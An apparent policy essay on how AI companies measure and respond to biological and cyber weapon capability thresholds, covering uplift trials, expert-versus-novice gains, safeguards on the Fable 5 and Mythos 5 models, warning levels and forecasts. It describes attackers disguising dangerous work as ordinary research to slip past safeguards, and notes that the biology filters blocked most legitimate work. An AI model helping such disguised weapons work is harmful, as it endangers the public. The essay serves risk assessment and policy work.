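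In cybersecurity, AI could exploit known flaws before it could find large numbers of new ones, as expected, but the gap was short. GPT-4 could exploit many known flaws in 2024, and two years later Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown ones. The gap may be longer in biology, where testing an idea takes more time. Crossing a known-threat threshold is a useful warning of novel threats only if the gap is long enough to prepare for them.

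The second premise is correct about the number of potential attackers. If one American in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, the country would have more than 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among its roughly 200,000 biology PhDs. However, intent may not be spread so evenly, and risk depends on more than the number of attackers. The following example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units of harm to compare a small gain for many people with a large gain for a few.

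| | People with basic training | Skilled teams |
|---|---|---|
| Number who try | 10,000 | 20 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.01% | 1% |
| Chance of success with AI | 0.03% | 6% |
| Extra successes because of AI | 2 | 1 |
| Harm per success | 1 | 10 |
| Extra harm because of AI | 2 | 10 |

Novices with basic training account for two thirds of the extra successes, but the skilled teams account for five sixths of the extra harm. The teams add more harm than the novices whenever one of their successes does more than twice as much harm as a novice's. The comparison also depends on how many people try. If AI encouraged 30,000 novices to try instead of 10,000, their extra harm would rise from 2 to 8, close to the teams' 10. Uplift trials don't measure whether AI encourages more people to try, because the researchers decide how many take part.

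A trial would probably miss both gains. With 1,000 novices in each group, the chance that nobody in either group succeeds is about two in three. Reliably detecting the teams' improvement would take more than 200 teams in each group. For rare and very harmful outcomes, researchers therefore have to measure intermediate progress, such as how many serious mistakes a plan contains.

The third premise is the weakest. Once a company has safeguards for a threshold, further evidence that its models have crossed it changes little. Anthropic acknowledges that it may then spend less time on the question. It becomes more important to know whether the safeguards work, and when a model that anyone can download will have the same ability. Capability tests can still change a company's decisions about thresholds its models have not yet crossed.

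### Do experts gain dangerous ability first?

Critics argue that novice trials will detect the risk too late. Experts know what to ask, recognize bad answers, and can fill in what the model leaves out, so they can use a model that would only mislead a beginner. By the time novices succeed in a trial, trained people may have had the same help for years. Trials as slow as Active Site's would add to the delay.

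Past attacks support this view. People with graduate degrees led the biological programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. A senior biodefence researcher probably carried out the fatal letter attacks in the United States in 2001. The biology cases Anthropic published in September 2026 also involved trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development, though Anthropic did not claim they intended harm.

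Evidence on how people use models also supports this. Esvelt, who already knew about a danger, got much better answers from a model than biologists who didn't know about it. Users who knew what to question caught more of Mythos 5.1's mistakes.

Experts have an advantage only if the user must supply the judgement. Agents have completed simulated cyberattacks from instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge, and Mythos Preview working alone wrote protocols about as good as those PhD biologists wrote with its help. When an agent can do an entire job, experts and novices gain the ability at almost the same time. Experts are likely to keep a longer lead in laboratory work, where someone has to carry out the plan and notice what has gone wrong.

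Some experts could make a known weapon without help, so AI would add little to the danger they pose, however well they used it. Trained people who are missing one or two skills may gain more. Active Site's trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience of the main laboratory skills. The CB-1 threshold applies to people with science degrees, many of whom have more experience than that, so the trial tested people at the lower end of the group it covers.

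Monitoring novices is useful mainly for judging how many people could become dangerous, while monitoring experts is useful mainly for timing, which matters more for early warning. A company that wanted to detect a danger before it spread would test trained people first and use novice trials to measure how far the ability had spread. Without laboratory trials of experts, nobody knows how much warning this would give.

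### Testing models on privately known dangers

Esvelt proposes that scientists who know of an unpublished danger check whether each new model can reason its way to it. This would detect help with novel threats more directly than relying on an expert's impression of whether an idea is new, because the scientists would already know the correct answer.

However, developers would need real dangers that had stayed secret, and each test would expose those secrets to more people and computers. Recognizing a danger is also only the first step towards a weapon, whereas CB-2 requires a team to be able to complete every step. The test would work better as an early warning than as proof that a model had crossed CB-2.

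### Stronger safeguards below the threshold

Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards before concluding that a model had crossed a threshold. It did so with Opus 4 in 2025 because it could not rule out CB-1 abilities, and again in June 2026 with a model it judged to be below CB-2.

Anthropic released that model to the public as Fable 5 and gave a small group access to Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a risky topic, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens, on average, in less than 5% of sessions across all topics. But in biology, the safeguards blocked almost everything.

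Anthropic explained why in an August post about narrowing the blocks, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). According to the post, the company's tests showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift, meaning abilities the user could not find anywhere else. Anthropic was particularly concerned about sophisticated attackers who disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. It knew the blocks would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for more precise ones would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

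The August update reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their research. Anthropic applied the same biological safeguards to Fable 5.1. When it released Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the public model and let organisations doing beneficial research apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

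These measures are close to what Anthropic's policy prescribes for CB-2, which is to extend its existing protections to a wider range of uses. The only other step in its plan is to identify the most worrying routes to new weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. Declaring that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would therefore have made little difference to what the public could do with the model.

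The threshold has more effect on what Anthropic recommends to the whole industry. The company thinks developers of models above CB-2 should be able to stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the models or reliably getting past their safeguards. But it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because less careful competitors might overtake it. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company had committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

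Companies can't settle these questions by experiment, because it would be unethical to test whether a model can help someone develop and use a new weapon. They have to rely on partial evidence, which the definition of CB-2 makes easy to discount. Showing that a model has crossed the threshold requires evidence about every step from design to use, whereas one serious weakness is enough to show that it hasn't. Mowshowitz thinks these judgements come down to "vibes", but adds that they usually lead to good decisions.

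The decision about Mythos 5 was a good one that did not depend on the threshold. But a company that adds safeguards at its own discretion can remove them the same way, and outsiders have no standard set in advance for judging either choice.

### Warning levels between the thresholds

One response is to keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would use something the company can measure, such as how long a task takes with and without the model, or how much an expert has to correct. The company would decide in advance which results would trigger which safeguards. Partial evidence would then count in favour of caution, and the company would have to justify not acting.

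The Frontier Model Forum notes that several companies' frameworks already have medium, high and critical levels, with safeguards that begin well before the risk becomes intolerable. But these levels describe broad abilities rather than specific measurements.

Choosing what to measure is the hard part, and supporters of risk thresholds have not yet proposed specific levels. As an invented example, suppose a project has four independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all four is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If AI raises the steps to 90% one at a time, the overall chance rises to about 2.4%, then 7.3%, 22% and 66%.

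| Steps that AI has made easier | Chance of completing the project | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | – |
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.6 points |
| 2 | 7.3% | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 21.9% | 14.6 points |
| 4 | 65.6% | 43.7 points |

Each improvement triples the chance of success, but the last adds 27 times as many percentage points as the first. A system that gave every step the same weight would exaggerate the early improvements and understate the late ones. Real steps also aren't independent, because a good design can make later work easier. Companies would need to know roughly how the steps combine to affect the chance of success before setting sensible thresholds.

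If every small improvement triggered a warning and forced a company to restrict its models, the restrictions would block a lot of useful research. The company might respond by setting the thresholds too high to catch real risks.

Companies can also revise thresholds that include precise numbers. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but the company revised the threshold's definition in both April and July 2026 and says it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Warning levels would still be an improvement if companies published every change and applied the old and new versions side by side for a while.

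### Forecasts of crossing dates

Forecasts can show whether people who follow these tests understand how quickly the risk is changing. A forecast posted online in the second half of 2025 gave median dates for four abilities. "Basic" help means support with existing threats, and "advanced" help means support with new research.

| Ability | Forecast | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic help for experts | Already reached | PhD biologists wrote better protocols with AI in an Anthropic trial |
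| Basic help for novices | Late 2025 | Anthropic assumes that its leading models have it, but no public laboratory trial has confirmed it |
| Advanced help for experts | Late 2026 | Anthropic judged in November that Mythos 5.2 fell short |
| Advanced help for novices | Early 2028 | Not yet due |

The forecast for novices looks accurate when judged by safeguards, but less clearly so when judged by success in a laboratory. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, also dated substantial AI help for people designing biological weapons to late 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. When it released GPT-5 that August, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Such careful statements make it almost impossible to say whether or when a model crossed the threshold.

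The forecast for experts is more informative because the forecaster based it on the length of tasks AI can complete reliably. The forecaster assumed that AI could give advanced help once it reliably completed tasks that take experts about eight hours, and expected 80% reliability on software tasks of that length around December 2026. METR reported in November 2026 that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours with 50% reliability. The forecaster estimated that the task length at 80% reliability is about a quarter of the length at 50%, which gives roughly seven hours.

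AI improved at software tasks almost exactly as expected but, in Anthropic's judgement, did not gain the ability to replace experts on new weapons. One reason may be that software is easier to check than biology, so progress in one is a poor guide to progress in the other. Another is that the CB-2 threshold is now higher than it was when the forecast was made. The forecast was about substantial help, which Anthropic accepts its models may already give.

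Other forecasts concern the harm itself. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, biology experts put the yearly risk of a human-caused biological catastrophe (more than 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage) at 0.3%. They thought it would rise to 1.5% once AI matched a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters expected a smaller rise, from 0.38% to 0.7%. We will not soon learn from events which group was right, because even at 1.5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of no such catastrophe in ten years.

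### Should cyber thresholds separate known from new flaws?

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Mowshowitz thinks it odd to leave them out of the main threat models, though he understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own. OpenAI's April 2025 framework had cyber thresholds. A model reached High if it could automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reached Critical if it could develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

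OpenAI's High level did not separate known flaws from unknown ones, and there are good reasons not to. Investigators can't always tell the two apart. Hiding a flaw's description also hinders recent models much less than it hindered GPT-4, so models would reach a threshold for unknown flaws very soon after one for known flaws.

Novelty also predicts harm poorly, as the HAWK and RSA results showed. An old software flaw can shut down a hospital that has not installed the fix, and a new one may be nearly harmless if few people use the program.

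Still, the distinction between known and unknown flaws matters for defence. Owners of vulnerable systems can usually install a fix for a known flaw, but with an unknown one they have to detect the attack or limit the damage. So it may be more useful to measure how many systems a model could attack before their owners could realistically protect them. This would include systems with unknown flaws and those with known flaws that AI can exploit within hours of publication.

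Anthropic's cyber safeguards instead restrict work according to how close it is to an attack. They let every user of Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, a kind of novel discovery that is useful to defenders, but block a range of riskier security work. This makes sense if the difficult step is turning a flaw into an attack, as it was for Opus 4.6 with Firefox. It gives less protection if an attacker can find a flaw with Fable 5.1 and exploit it with another model.

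A cyber threshold could instead be based on both the user's skill and the target's defences. For example, a company could measure whether a person with no security training can use an agent to take over a simulated network with active defenders, and how much this costs. It could report separately whether the attack needed a previously unknown flaw, without making the threshold depend on it.

### Measuring ease of checking and removed bottlenecks

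If ease of checking explains where AI makes discoveries, companies should also monitor how quickly people can test an AI's ideas in each field. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 measures this. The same model could become much more useful if someone built a better simulator or an automated laboratory like the one in OpenAI's chemistry project.

An indicator of how easily a field can test ideas would record the time and cost of one test, how often the test gives the wrong answer, and whether an expert has to interpret the result. The cost of one confirmed success combines several of these. If a test costs $10 and 1 idea in 1,000 works, a success costs about $10,000. If automation cuts the cost of a test to $1, a success with the same model costs about $1,000. For dangerous subjects, companies could take these measurements on harmless problems that need similar equipment.

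Bottleneck indicators measure what still stops people. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing whether AI helps significantly more than other resources with each stage of making a threat, from assessing ideas to running research without human help. Several measurements could show that a bottleneck was disappearing:

- the time a trained team needs for a stage, with and without AI
- the number of serious errors that an expert has to correct
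- the gap between novices and experts who use the same model
- the time before a freely downloadable model performs as well

If novices improved with the model and the gap between them and experts narrowed, that would suggest the model was replacing expertise rather than adding to it, provided the test was not too easy for the experts. CB-2 is meant to detect something close to this replacement of expertise, which a company could measure with defensive tasks. Anthropic's crop-protection exercise was a small step, but a proper measurement would need more teams and a group working without AI.

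These indicators could mislead too. A team might save days on reading and calculation but still spend months on the one experiment that decides whether an idea works. Then a large average improvement would hardly change the danger. Companies would do better to monitor the slowest remaining step and, whenever AI or better equipment removes it, identify the next slowest.
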